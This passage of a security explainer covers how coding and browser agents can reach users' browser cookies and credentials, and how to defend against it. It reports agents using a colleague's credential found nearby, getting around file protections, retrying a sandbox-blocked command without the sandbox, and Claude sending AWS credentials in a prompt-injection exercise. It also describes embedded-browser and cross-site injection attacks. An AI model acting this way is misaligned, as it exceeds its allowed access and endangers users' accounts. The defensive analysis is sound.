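Lim and Neo also measured how often models do something similar. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway, and had another model continue it by simulating the user and the results of the agent's commands. The user asked the agent to upload code and open a pull request, a proposal to merge the code into a project. The service rejected the agent's own credential, but a nearby file contained a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often, ahead of Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

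These rates apply when an agent is already stuck and a working credential is easy to find. A Firefox cookie is nearly as easy to use, though the agent would first have to think of looking in the browser. Chrome's encrypted cookies take several more steps, and at each one the model could recognise that it is overstepping, so the rate would probably be lower. But even a 1% rate is too high for a developer who runs hundreds of sessions a month.

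In another of their scenarios, the agent needed to edit a protected file, and all three models sometimes got around the protection. After the researchers added an explicit prohibition to the project's instruction file, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing this entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. Telling an agent to stay out of the browser profile is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't work on every model.

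Agents can also take credentials because someone tells them to. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step was to read the colleague's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have helped, since the instruction came from the user and contained nothing unusual for the model to detect. The same reasoning applies to any readable file that contains a credential, including Firefox's cookie store.

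None of these cases involved a browser's cookies. A few incidents came closer:

- Willison, a software developer, asked Claude to find out why a web page had a horizontal scrollbar, then left the computer for a few minutes. On returning, Willison saw the agent open a window in their regular Firefox. There is no sign that it used any of the logins there.
- In *My Security Sensor Just Flagged My AI Assistant*, a Windows user reports that the browser component inside the Claude Desktop app was using their everyday Edge profile, including its cookie file. Such components normally have a separate profile. The report covers one machine, and nobody seems to have confirmed it elsewhere.
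- *I Audited a Claude Code Plugin That Reads All Your Browser Cookies* examines a testing plugin that reads and decrypts cookies from Chrome, Firefox and Safari so that its tests can run while logged in. Here the access is the plugin's purpose, although it extends to the user's bank and email as well as the site under test.

No agent in any of them took a session cookie from a cookie store on its own initiative. One likely reason is that developers' machines hold many credentials that are easier to use. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for giving agents safer logins, calls these "ambient bearer secrets", which any program near the agent can read and which work from anywhere. It cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. A token in a configuration file needs no decryption, and the agent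 is often already able to use it.

Some of these easier-to-obtain credentials are also in the browser profile. Security researchers at Origin found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, stored its login tokens there unencrypted, so any program running as the user could read them.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Monitoring like OpenAI's tracks what the model does, so it could easily miss a malicious package that copies cookies while the agent installs it.

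### Blocking the profile by path

The easiest protection is a rule that stops the agent from reading browser profiles. In Claude Code, a permission rule that denies Read access to the profile folders works better than the sandbox's `denyRead` list, because Claude Code applies the rule to both the built-in Read tool and the sandbox, while `denyRead` doesn't affect the Read tool. With the sandbox off, however, the rule can't reliably stop a script that opens the files itself.

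Codex has had similar rules since version 0.125, released in April 2026, and administrators can enforce them for a whole organisation. MCP servers run outside Codex's sandbox, though, and can read files that the agent can't. The rules also don't apply in full-access mode, but administrators can prohibit that mode.

Developers who copy the published examples still leave their cookies exposed. Vaughan's sample configurations block access to SSH keys, cloud logins, encryption keys and the GitHub command-line tool's login, but not to browser profiles. Anthropic's main example covers AWS credentials and SSH keys. Developers have to add the browser folders themselves, and the list can be long on a machine with several browsers, a Snap package and a few Electron apps.

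Hardly any coding task needs a browser profile, so blocking access to one does little harm. The main weakness is that the rule covers only a location, and the same data may exist elsewhere. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent software, gives the example of a hard link, a second name for the same file that stays readable when a rule blocks the first. Backups can also leave the data readable.

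Tools that share logins with agents can create more copies of cookies. The tool agentcookie, which gives agents on a second machine the user's logged-in sessions, keeps an unencrypted cookie database in its own folder in the home directory. On a Mac, it can also let later tools read Chrome's Keychain item without another prompt after the user enters their password once. The macOS row of the table would then change from "depends on a prompt" to "usable cookie" for that machine.

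Claude Code can also "mask" a credential, so that commands receive a placeholder and a local proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved sites. Masking would suit session cookies well in principle, but Claude Code can only mask text files, so it blocks cookie databases instead.

### Blocking everything outside the project

A broader setting avoids the need for a list. It blocks reads outside the working directory, and it also removes sandboxed commands' access to the home directory and other places that hold user files, apart from certain exceptions. Combined with a strict sandbox, the settings file looks like this:

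```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

`failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. On Linux, the developer should also install the socket filter. The block extends to mounted volumes, which probably include the Windows drive in WSL2.

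This combination would have stopped the attempt on the GNOME laptop, because the script couldn't have opened the cookie store. It is more disruptive than blocking a short list of folders, because some tools keep settings, caches or login details in the home directory and may fail until the developer makes an exception. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so developers who use it have to let its commands run outside, where they have full access again.

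MCP servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox boundary. To cover them, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. On native Windows, only a container or a virtual machine is realistic, because Claude Code's own sandbox doesn't run there.

### Moving the agent out of the user's account

With all the settings described so far, the agent still runs under the developer's user account, and Joshi notes that anything it runs outside the sandbox can read all the developer's files.

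If the agent runs under a separate operating system account and the developer's home directory is closed to other users, neither the agent nor the MCP servers and hooks it starts can open the developer's browser profile. The new account also has its own Keychain, keyring and DPAPI secrets, so the agent can't retrieve the developer's keys. This protects even Firefox, and it doesn't depend on the agent's own settings.

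The main drawback of running the agent under a separate account is inconvenience. Both accounts need access to the project files, which often leads to permission errors, and the agent's account needs its own tools and configuration. The separation fails if that account has administrator rights. It also doesn't help if the agent writes malicious or careless code into the project and the developer runs it under their own account, because that code can read the cookies. Reviewing build scripts and tests before running them reduces this risk, though few people do so every time.

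A container gives the agent its own file system on the same machine. If the developer shares only the project folder with it, the agent has no browser profile to read and normally can't reach the Keychain or keyring. OpenAI publishes an example for Codex that also limits network access to a list of approved addresses. Containers suit web and server projects, but they usually run Linux, so they can't build a Mac app.

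Developers can easily undo a container's protection for the sake of convenience. Some share their whole home directory so that the agent has their usual settings, which also lets it read their cookies. Others give the agent access to Docker's control socket, which Anthropic warns effectively gives it access to the host machine. Even a well-configured container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI cautions that if Codex's inner sandbox is switched off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own login.

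A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent its own operating system kernel. Anthropic built the first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, this way. The virtual machine contained the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings, while credentials stayed in the host's keychain. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, so Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model outside it. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor what was happening inside the virtual machine.

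The boundary is also imperfect. TechRadar reports that researchers got an agent out of a local Cowork virtual machine and into the host Mac's files, and that Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. Even without escaping, an agent can leak what it has been given. In another case, hidden instructions in a file led Cowork to upload documents to an attacker's Anthropic account through an address that the network rules had to allow. That attack would not have exposed a browser profile outside the shared folder.

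Most developers seem to use none of these measures. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which builds a lightweight virtual machine for agents on Macs, surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's own contacts and university, so the figure is only a rough indication. Common complaints included setting up tools and logins from scratch and difficulty sharing files.

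Isolation works partly because the agent starts without the developer's sessions, but having to log in again can lead people to weaken it. If a developer signs in to a browser inside the container so that the agent can see the dashboard, that browser creates a new cookie store that the agent can reach. In a Linux container, Chrome would usually protect that store only with the published key. Signing in with a test account that has few permissions is much safer than using the developer's own account.

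## Sessions reached through a running browser or copied for the agent

Encryption protects cookies only while they are on disk. To load a page from the company dashboard, Chrome has to decrypt the developer's session cookie and send it to the site, so a program that controls the running browser can act as the developer without the encryption key. Developers also share their sessions with agents on purpose, by connecting an agent to their browser or by copying cookies into another browser.

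### Remote debugging

Chrome's built-in DevTools let web developers inspect pages and network traffic. Remote debugging, which many testing tools depend on, lets another program use DevTools through a network port or a pipe (a direct channel between two programs). A program that reaches the port can inspect pages, run commands and interact with tabs, according to Browserless' *How to Use Chrome Remote Debugging and When to Go Further*. It can also request cookies, which Chrome returns decrypted, including those that `HttpOnly` hides from web pages.

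Before 2025, any program running as the user could start Chrome with remote debugging on and the everyday profile loaded, which bypassed every protection of the key. Harris (2025) explains in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, Google's announcement that it was restricting the method, that people had discussed it since 2018 but attackers used it more after Chrome introduced app-bound encryption. Harris also credits app-bound encryption with a substantial reduction in account hijacking through stolen cookies, but gives no figures.

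Chrome 136, released on 29 April 2025 according to Google's *Chrome 136* (2025), closed this route for the default profile. On Windows, macOS and Linux, it ignores the debugging switches unless the developer also specifies a different user data directory. A new directory starts without any of the user's logins. Harris adds that a non-standard directory uses a different encryption key, which fits Windows better than macOS, where all of a user's Chrome profiles share one secret.

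Chromium's source code includes this directory check only in Google's own desktop builds, so other Chromium-based browsers don't get it automatically. Chrome for Testing, a version of Chrome for automation, also keeps the old behaviour. Even where the check applies, it doesn't protect accounts that a developer signs in to in the separate directory, because any local program that can reach the port while it is open can use those sessions. Administrators can turn off remote debugging by policy.

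### Connections that the user approves

The Chrome DevTools MCP server is Google's add-on that lets coding agents use DevTools. By default, it starts Chrome with its own profile, stored under `.cache/chrome-devtools-mcp` in the home directory. Osmani's *Give your AI eyes* explains that this keeps the agent's browsing separate from the user's.

Many developers wanted the opposite, because the page they needed help with was behind a login. In December 2025, Google announced a way for agents to connect to the browser the developer is already using, in Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025). It works as follows:

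1. The developer turns on remote debugging in Chrome's settings, where it is off by default.
2. The developer configures the MCP server to look for a running browser.
3. Each time the server asks for a connection, Chrome shows a dialog, and the developer allows or refuses it.
4. While the connection lasts, Chrome displays a banner saying that automated test software is controlling it.

This solves the earlier dashboard problem without the agent having to search for cookies. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* uses almost the same example, in which a developer has the company's staging dashboard open and asks why a tooltip on one chart doesn't appear.

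The access extends beyond the dashboard, however. Google warns that the agent can reach all data in the browser profile, including open tabs, local storage and cookies, and advises developers to connect only agents they trust. Someone who clicks "Allow" to fix a tooltip may also give the agent access to webmail and bank accounts open in other tabs.

Chrome's dialog still has advantages over the Keychain prompt on a Mac. Approving the Keychain prompt gives the agent a key that also works on later copies of the cookie store, whereas Chrome asks for approval again at the next connection. The banner also shows the developer that the agent is connected. But an agent could copy session cookies during an approved connection, and those copies would keep working after the connection ended.

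The server has several settings that narrow what an agent can do:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `--isolated` | Off | Uses a temporary profile and deletes it when the browser closes |
| `--allowedUrlPattern` | No limit | Restricts network access to listed addresses (needs Chrome 149 or later) |
| `--redactNetworkHeaders` | Off | Removes sensitive header lines before the agent sees them |
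| `--javascriptEvaluation` | On | If set to false, stops the agent running its own scripts in pages |

Header redaction matters most for session cookies. Google suggests having the agent investigate a failed network request, among other uses. With redaction off, the request details may include the `Cookie` line, and the session cookie then goes to the model's provider as part of the conversation. A developer who connects an agent to their own browser has little reason to leave redaction off.

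Google's statements about its data collection are inconsistent. Google promises in its auto-connect guide that the server sends no browser data or telemetry to Google. But in the server's configuration reference, Google lists usage statistics as on by default, and performance traces send page addresses to a Google service unless the developer turns this off. Neither setting appears to involve cookies, although an internal page's address can be confidential.

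### Tools that copy cookies into another browser

Some tools copy the user's cookies instead of connecting to their browser. The agent gets its own browser, already logged in, and the user can keep working in theirs. Each copied session then exists in two places, and the copy is often protected differently from the original.

| Tool | What it copies | Where the copy goes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork's built-in browser | Cookies and site data for the sites the user selects | A browser inside Claude Desktop, on the same computer |
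| gstack, the add-on collection for Claude Code | Cookies for the sites the user selects | A headless browser, which runs without a window, normally on the same computer |
| Browserbase's cookie-sync add-on | Cookies from local Chrome, optionally only for certain sites | A browser profile on Browserbase's servers |

Anthropic added the built-in browser to Cowork in August 2026. When it first opens, it offers to import cookies from a browser the user chooses. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, every site in the list starts selected, with banks, email and sign-in providers labelled and at the top. In late August, the same page described a default that left those three groups unselected.

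The newer default is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice on the same page, which strongly discourages using the browser for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. Cowork blocks some high-risk sites and asks before Claude acts on a site for the first time, so importing a bank login doesn't give Claude unrestricted use of the account. But a user who accepts the import without changing anything still creates a second copy of that login.

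The import covers Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium and Firefox on macOS and Linux, but only Firefox on Windows, and it never covers Safari. Anthropic gives no reason for these gaps, but they match the cases where other programs have the most trouble reading cookies. App-bound encryption protects most Chrome installations on Windows, and reading Safari's data requires Full Disk Access.

Anthropic's help page doesn't specify whether Claude Desktop encrypts imported cookies. Claude Desktop is an Electron app, so it may not. If so, importing a login from Chrome would leave a previously encrypted cookie usable by any program that can read the file. Importing one from Firefox would remove no protection, because Firefox already stores cookies unencrypted.

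Imported logins also last beyond the task. When the user signs in to a site in the built-in browser, that login remains available to Claude in later Cowork sessions on the same computer. Cookie import is on by default for organisations on Team and Enterprise plans. If an administrator turns it off, cookies already imported stay until they expire or the user clears them, according to Anthropic's guide for administrators. Signing out on the website usually invalidates both copies, because the server deletes its record of the session. Clearing cookies in one browser removes only that browser's copy.

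gstack's import serves a narrower purpose. Tan, in *Setup Browser Cookies*, recommends it before an agent tests pages that require a login. The protection of the copy depends on how the headless browser starts. On Linux, automated browsers normally use the published key, so a copy saved to disk would be weaker than an original protected by a keyring.

Browserbase's *Cookie Sync* copies cookies off the computer. The tool requires remote debugging, so the local browser supplies the cookies already decrypted, and Browserbase stores them in a persistent profile that an agent can open later. File permissions, the Keychain and the keyring do not protect this copy. Its safety depends on Browserbase's security and on an API key that the developer puts in an environment variable, where programs started from the same terminal can read it. Anyone who steals that key can presumably open the synced sessions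 too.

Programs without a browser can also use copied cookies. The Go library *sweetcookie* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) lets command-line programs load cookies from Chrome, Firefox or Safari, and the programmer can request specific cookies from one site. This limits what is copied but not what the program can access, because reading even one Chrome cookie requires the key to all of them.

*Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* (2026), a survey of nine agent products, describes how Devin, a cloud coding agent, can save a logged-in browser profile and share it with a whole team. Devin's documentation, as quoted in the survey, says the saved profile omits passwords, "so the profile carries session state, not credentials." This distinction is misleading because a session cookie is a bearer credential for as long as the session lasts. Browser Use Cloud, another product in the survey, uploads the user's entire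 Chrome profile, including passwords.

A fresh login avoids copying anything from the user's browser. In ChatGPT Work, the user signs in through a secure form that sends the password directly to the agent's browser without exposing it to the model. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* adds that ChatGPT checks the login page for signs of phishing. The model can still act in the account afterwards, but the agent has its own session, which the user can often end without logging themselves out.

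### The EMBRACE findings

A separate browser isolates the agent only if pages inside it can't reach the rest of the computer. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security published attacks on the browsers built into five coding tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Claude Desktop and VS Code. It called the pattern EMBRACE, short for an embedded browser trusted like a real one.

*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) describes tests of three rules that ordinary browsers enforce: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. The vendors had loosened their browsers' restrictions so that the agent could preview projects and read tabs, and every product broke one of the rules.

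| Tool | What an attacker could do | Status at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read the user's files after one click | Not fixed; OpenAI said it was working on it |
| VS Code | Read the user's files after one click | Not fixed; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | Read the user's files after one click | Unclear; Anthropic declined this report but accepted another company's |
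| Cursor | Run a program after one key press | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address in the address bar | Fixed on 13 October, before Forever reported it |

The file-reading attack started with a project that looked like a financial report. The developer asked the agent to set it up, the agent offered a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicked it. The page could then read files across the disk and send them out. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted local pages to the project folder, but the restriction did not cover background scripts that a page started. Codex had no such restriction.

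On their own machine, the researchers collected SSH keys, access tokens and configuration files containing secrets. Neither Zorz nor KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) mentions cookies among them. But the attack lets a stranger read files, so it would presumably have exposed the cookies that a file-reading agent can use, such as Firefox's. Blocking the browser profile in the agent's settings might not help, because the web page, not the agent, reads the files.

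In the Cursor attack, a web page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent tried again without the sandbox, although nothing on the page told it to. Claude Code's strict sandbox mode prevents this kind of retry. The researchers noted that the attack's success depended on which model the agent used.

Anthropic and Microsoft defended their products by pointing to Workspace Trust, the prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Weizman's argument is more convincing, because a developer who trusts a project enough to ask an agent about it hasn't necessarily agreed to let the project's web pages read their SSH keys. An ordinary browser restricts local pages much more tightly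 without asking the user.

KIberblick points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so the report also serves as advertising, but considers its technical details well documented. KIberblick advises developers to view unfamiliar local pages in their ordinary browser. It also suggests signing in to accounts there, since an embedded browser's address bar may be wrong. An agent that needs a login would then have to share the user's own browser or use cookies copied from it.

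### Sharing the user's browser or giving the agent its own

An extension is the most common way to let an agent work in the user's own browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, Claude uses the logins the user already has, on the current tab and any others the user drags into its tab group. The extension has passed seven million downloads, according to AI Central's *open sesame*. OpenAI released an extension for Codex in May 2026. Microsoft offers a similar extension for its automation tool Playwright and recommends it for sites with two-factor authentication or single sign-on, where one company login opens many services.

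The alternative is a separate profile in which the developer signs in only to the accounts the agent needs:

| | Extension in the user's own browser | Separate profile with chosen logins |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts within reach | Potentially every account open in that browser | Only those the developer signed in to |
| New logins to set up | None | One for each site, repeated when the session expires |
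| Where the session cookies are | The user's own cookie store | A second cookie store, sometimes with weaker encryption |
| What a site's records show | The user's normal session | A separate session, or a separate account if the developer created one |

Sharing the browser lets the agent continue from the exact state the user reached, such as a half-completed checkout, without anyone having to create a password or access token that could end up in a configuration file. Google notes that agents often fail when asked to sign in for themselves. Willison, who is very sceptical of browser agents because of prompt injection, described a good experience with one in December 2025. Claude used a logged-in account at the hosting company Cloudflare to find a setting that Willison couldn't, while Willison "watched what it was doing here like a hawk".

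Few people will watch every task that closely, and one mistake in a shared browser puts many accounts at risk. Browsers normally keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which stops a page from reading another site's data even when one is embedded in the other. Researchers at the University of Washington explain that this is why someone can visit an unsafe site while logged in to their bank.

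An agent that looks at the whole page can see content that the page's own scripts can't. A malicious page could embed another site where the user is logged in, then instruct the agent to copy what it sees into a form. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* reports that the university's team tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found that four met the conditions for this attack. The team completed the attack against ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI has since retired. Firefox's AI mode did best because it showed the agent only a limited view of the page, which also made it the least capable.

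Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports data leaking from one site to another in several agentic browsers and compares the attacks to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes how one malicious extension could take over the AI features of five products, including Claude. An agent that shares the user's browser is therefore also exposed to every extension the user has installed there.

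A separate profile reduces what an attacker can gain from prompt injection, though it doesn't prevent the injection itself. If the profile is logged in only to the dashboard, an attacker using a malicious page has no webmail or bank session to exploit there. That outweighs the possibly weaker encryption of the profile's cookie store, because the agent already has permission to use the accounts logged in there.

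A separate profile protects least when the agent runs as the same user without a sandbox. The agent can still open the developer's main cookie store, so the profile also needs a rule that blocks reads there. Single sign-on weakens the separation too, because signing in to the dashboard through the company's login provider usually leaves a session with that provider. The agent may then be able to open the developer's email, documents and payroll without another password. A test account that can open only the dashboard avoids this. If the company can't provide one, connecting the agent to the developer's browser for a single task, with the other accounts signed out and the developer watching, may be no riskier than a profile that stays logged in for weeks.

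## Stolen sessions and the binding of sessions to a device

In August 2026, Anthropic told some Claude users that someone else had been using their accounts. Malware had copied login sessions from their computers, and an attacker was replaying them. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which Google released for Chrome on Windows earlier that year, can cut the useful life of a copied cookie from weeks to minutes. DBSC protects much less against a program that stays on the user's machine, such as a coding agent.

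### The Claude session thefts

Anthropic described the thefts in an email to affected users, some of whom posted it online. According to Zorz's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026), Anthropic named five infostealers on Windows (Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed) and one, Atomic Stealer, on a small number of Macs. Phones and tablets did not appear to be involved.

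These infostealers take whatever they find, including saved passwords, browser cookies and the credentials of other local apps. According to the email, quoted in Security Affairs' *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*, a "bad actor" had then begun picking out the Claude sessions and using them. Anthropic had no reason to think that Claude had installed the malware or that using Claude had caused the infection. The user who posted the email on Reddit blamed a pirated game from a Russian underground forum.

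The attacker mainly used up capacity that the victims had paid for. Anthropic told users that this was the likely cause if their usage limits seemed to refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) explains that subscribers can prepay for extra usage and have Claude buy more credit automatically when the balance runs low, so a thief could also trigger further purchases at the victim's expense. Some hijacked accounts end up with resellers. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* cites research by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 on "transfer stations", services that pool stolen credentials and sell cheap access to AI models.

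Two-factor authentication didn't help, because the attacker never logged in. According to Anthropic's help pages, people sign in to Claude through Google or a link sent to their email address, so any second factor protects the Google or email account. After the login, Claude's server issues its own session, and replaying that session doesn't involve Google or the email provider. Company single sign-on has the same gap wherever a site relies on its own cookie after the login provider has authenticated the employee.

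Anthropic signed out the affected sessions, removed saved payment methods and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. It also warned that it might sign people out again if it saw more misuse, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections*. Signing a user out makes the stolen session useless, but if the computer is still infected, the malware can copy the new session created at the next login. Anthropic therefore told users to remove the malware first, and to add their card again only after securing their email account and changing the passwords saved in their browser.

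Anthropic didn't disclose how many people were affected, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026).

### How many stolen logins circulate

Okta, a company that sells login services, studied a batch of infostealer data that someone released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Sellers give away some of their data to attract paying subscribers. The batch came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. For each provider, Okta counted the distinct login tokens stored as cookies and how many had not passed their expiry date:

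| Provider | Login tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

About 7% of the machines held an Anthropic login. A token that had not yet expired may still have stopped working, because a site can end a session before the cookie's expiry date.

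Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens. This seems to rely on counting every Google login as AI-related, since one login covers all Google services, from Gmail to Gemini. ChatGPT isn't in the table because OpenAI uses a different format, an encrypted token that only the server can read. Okta found 2,937 login tokens of this type, most from OpenAI, and an attacker can replay these too.

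One of the machines was a Windows 11 computer in Israel whose owner had downloaded an infected copy of the game *Hearts of Iron IV*. The malware took a ChatGPT session from the owner's third Chrome profile, so keeping accounts in separate profiles gave no protection.

### WardenStealer and Aoki

Recent infostealers also look for coding agents' files. In *Warden Stealer*, Krejsa and Rubín describe a Windows infostealer that its developers have advertised on underground forums since August 2026. It includes a bypass for Chrome's app-bound encryption. At first, only some versions collected data from Claude, Codex, Grok and Cursor, apparently because individual customers had added rules for them. On 29 September, the developers announced that stealing coding agents' tokens was a standard feature.

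Aoki changed in a similar way. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that Symantec's researchers found early versions taking data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The newest version they found also takes cookies from Claude's desktop app and ChatGPT, Claude and Codex settings files, and tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini. *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point has identified an infostealer called Aokigahara with much the same targets. It is unclear whether Aoki and Aokigahara are the same malware.

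The published counts are hard to compare. The security company Gen, where Krejsa and Rubín work, saw more than 5,000 samples of WardenStealer in 30 days, according to Rubín in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*. The paper calls the malware CallbackBeaver. Each sample is a distinct file, and the developers keep altering their files to avoid detection, so the count is a poor guide to the number of victims.

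SpyCloud counted more than 130,000 WardenStealer infections between August and early November, according to InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026). InternetUA took the figure from RBC-Ukraine, which cites the site Cyber Press. None of these reports explains how SpyCloud counted the infections. Coker gives no victim count for Aoki.

Gen detected infostealers of all kinds on the computers of more than 3.3 million customers in the first half of 2026. In discussing two other families that target agents' data, Rubín cautions that such figures count detections, not successful infections.

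### Cookies, token files and API keys

Infostealers collect three kinds of credential that give access to AI accounts, and each needs a different response:

- A session cookie is in a browser profile or in the similar folder of a desktop app.
- A token file lets a program such as a coding agent stay signed in. It may hold a refresh token as well as a short-lived access token.
- An API key lets a program use a service and bills the owner. It has no login session behind it, and often works until the owner cancels it.

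Okta found only 24 working API keys in the Telegram batch, across four AI services. But it cites an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits after someone stole a single key.

Anthropic's email described stolen login sessions, which Zorz and Malwarebytes explain as browser cookies. The malware also collected credentials from other apps. WardenStealer's new feature concerns token files, and Aoki takes browser cookies, app credentials and token files.

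The thefts confirm that a program with a user's ordinary permissions can copy sessions that other people then use. A coding agent with command access has the same permissions. But no agent took the cookies in these cases, and coding agents were involved only because their files were targets. Tests such as Lim and Neo's are much better evidence of how often an agent would misuse a login it found than the number of malware infections is.

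### How DBSC works

With an ordinary session cookie, the server checks only whether the value is correct. DBSC adds a regular check that the browser is still on the device where the user logged in. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, describes the exchange between Chrome and a website. For the code-hosting site `git.example`, it would work like this:

1. The developer logs in as usual. The site's reply contains a header line, `Secure-Session-Registration`, which tells the browser that the site wants to bind the session.
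2. Chrome creates a pair of keys for this session. The private key can sign data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. On Windows, Chrome protects the private key with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip designed so that programs can use a key without being able to copy it.
3. Chrome sends the public key to a registration address on the site. The site stores the key and replies with the settings for the session.
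4. The site issues a short-lived cookie, which Chrome sends with each request in the normal way.
5. When this cookie is about to expire, Chrome contacts a refresh address. The site answers with a challenge, a value that it wants the browser to sign.
6. Chrome has the private key sign the challenge and returns the result. The site checks it with the public key and issues a new short-lived cookie. If the signature is missing or wrong, the site can refuse.

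The last two steps repeat while the session lasts and someone is using the site. The user sees none of this and doesn't have to log in again at each renewal.

Signing every request would leave no usable cookie to steal, but it would slow pages down. Short-lived cookies avoid most of that delay. They also make DBSC easier to adopt, because a site needs to add only the registration and refresh addresses, and its other pages can keep using cookies. Chrome creates a separate key pair for each session to stop sites from using the keys for tracking.

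### A cookie copied at minute zero

Each site chooses how long its bound cookies last. Suppose that `git.example` uses 10 minutes and requires a new login after 14 days. Malware copies a cookie just after the site has issued it, sends it to a thief and then deletes itself:

| Time | The developer's browser | The stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Receives a 10-minute cookie | Reaches the thief's machine |
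| Minute 4 | Loads pages normally | Works, so the thief can read the account |
| Minute 10 | Signs a challenge and receives a second cookie | Expires |
| Minute 11 | Uses the second cookie | Can't be renewed, because the thief has no key to sign the challenge |
| Day 14 | Asks the developer to log in again | Has been useless since minute 10 |

A copy of an ordinary 14-day cookie could have worked about 2,000 times as long as one that expires after ten minutes. Ten minutes may still be enough to download private code or messages, particularly with a script. But it's too short for the usual trade in stolen data, where a buyer may search files from thousands of machines long after the theft.

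The result also depends on the site's server enforcing the 10-minute limit itself, as with any session timeout, and on the site no longer accepting any older, long-lived cookie as sufficient proof of a login. Google's design lets sites use DBSC to replace their existing cookies or to supplement them, so a careless site could still accept a stolen long-lived cookie.

### From Token Binding to the Windows release

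An earlier attempt to solve the same problem, Token Binding, became an internet standard in October 2018. It tied cookies to a key that the browser had to prove it held on each encrypted connection. Supporting it required changing the software that handles encryption, which large sites often run on separate machines from the website. Google removed its experimental support from Chrome around the time the standard appeared, and few websites used it.

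Google proposed DBSC in April 2024 and emphasised that the design had to be practical for sites of every size. DBSC moves the check out of the encrypted connection and into ordinary web requests. Google was already testing a prototype on some Google accounts and hoped to open trials to other websites by the end of the year. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), the developers' request for approval to release the feature, lists a first trial that began with Chrome 135 in spring 2025 and a second that ran from Chrome 142 to 144.

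The World Wide Web Consortium's architecture reviewers preferred a simpler building block that left renewals to the website, whereas in DBSC the browser starts them. Yasskin, a developer in the discussion below the notice, summarised their concern as a prediction that tailoring DBSC to its first partners would help those partners adopt it but make the design harder to adapt later. Birgisson, one of the feature's contacts, replied that website-led renewals would require changes throughout large sites and a lot of work from smaller sites built on standard frameworks. Google went ahead, and putting adoption first seems reasonable given how little use Token Binding got.

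Google's announcements differ on which version of Chrome introduced DBSC. Rubery and the release notice give Chrome 145. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, April 2026) describes it as entering public availability on Chrome 146. Most likely, DBSC first shipped in 145, and 146 was the current version at the time of the wider announcement. Rubery mentions in the release discussion that Finch, Google's system for switching features on remotely, controlled DBSC, so some users of Chrome 145 may have received it later than others.

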